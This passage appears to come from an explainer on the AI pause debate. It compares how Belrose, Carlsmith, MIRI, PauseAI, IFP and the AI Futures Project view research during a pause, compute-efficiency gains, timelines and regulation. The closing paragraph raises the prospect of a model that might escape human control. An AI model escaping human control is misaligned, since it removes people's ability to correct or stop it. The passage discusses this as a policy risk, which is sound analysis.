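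They also disagree about how much safety research can achieve without stronger models. Belrose argued that research before 2020 went badly because there were no general-purpose AI systems to study, and expected the same to happen during a pause. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because a pause then would have left researchers with models like GPT-4, while today's models can do a good deal of AI research themselves. Carlsmith hopes that AI will eventually do most of the alignment work, and therefore wants any pause to leave room for research on real AI systems. PauseAI would approve some training runs for a similar reason.

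Restrictions may also become less reliable the longer they last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a halted leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Such progress would probably slow during a pause, but Carlsmith still expects restrictions to be much more reliable for a few years than for decades. MIRI's plan may need decades, so it depends more on whether governments can restrict research into algorithms.

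IFP is less certain than the AI Futures Project that a dangerous acceleration is coming. It wants any policy to target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the use of existing AI, and be worth having even if the acceleration never happens. It also doesn't want the policy to put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or to create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Even under IFP's version of pacing, AI could improve much faster than it does today.

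Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about timing too. Their median forecasts for AI that fully automates coding range from 2027 to 2030. Some think an aggressive slowdown today would clearly be good, while others think it would help slightly or make little difference. They all support a moderate slowdown now, so that governments and companies learn how to manage one.

Some opponents of a pause accept that fast development may be dangerous but trust regulators even less. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* argues that a committee would be worse than competition, partly because restrictions probably would not last and would create destructive incentives. It does not claim that going fast is safe. Séb Krier made a related criticism of Plan A, which the AI Futures Project quotes in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He thinks the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too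 little room for trial and error. The project replied that the opposite is true.

Its proposals for the United States do leave room for adjustment, for example in the share of compute that companies must spend on safety research. Trial and error works for that kind of rule because a government can correct a badly chosen share. It works much less well for deciding whether to build a model that might escape human control, since there may be no second chance.
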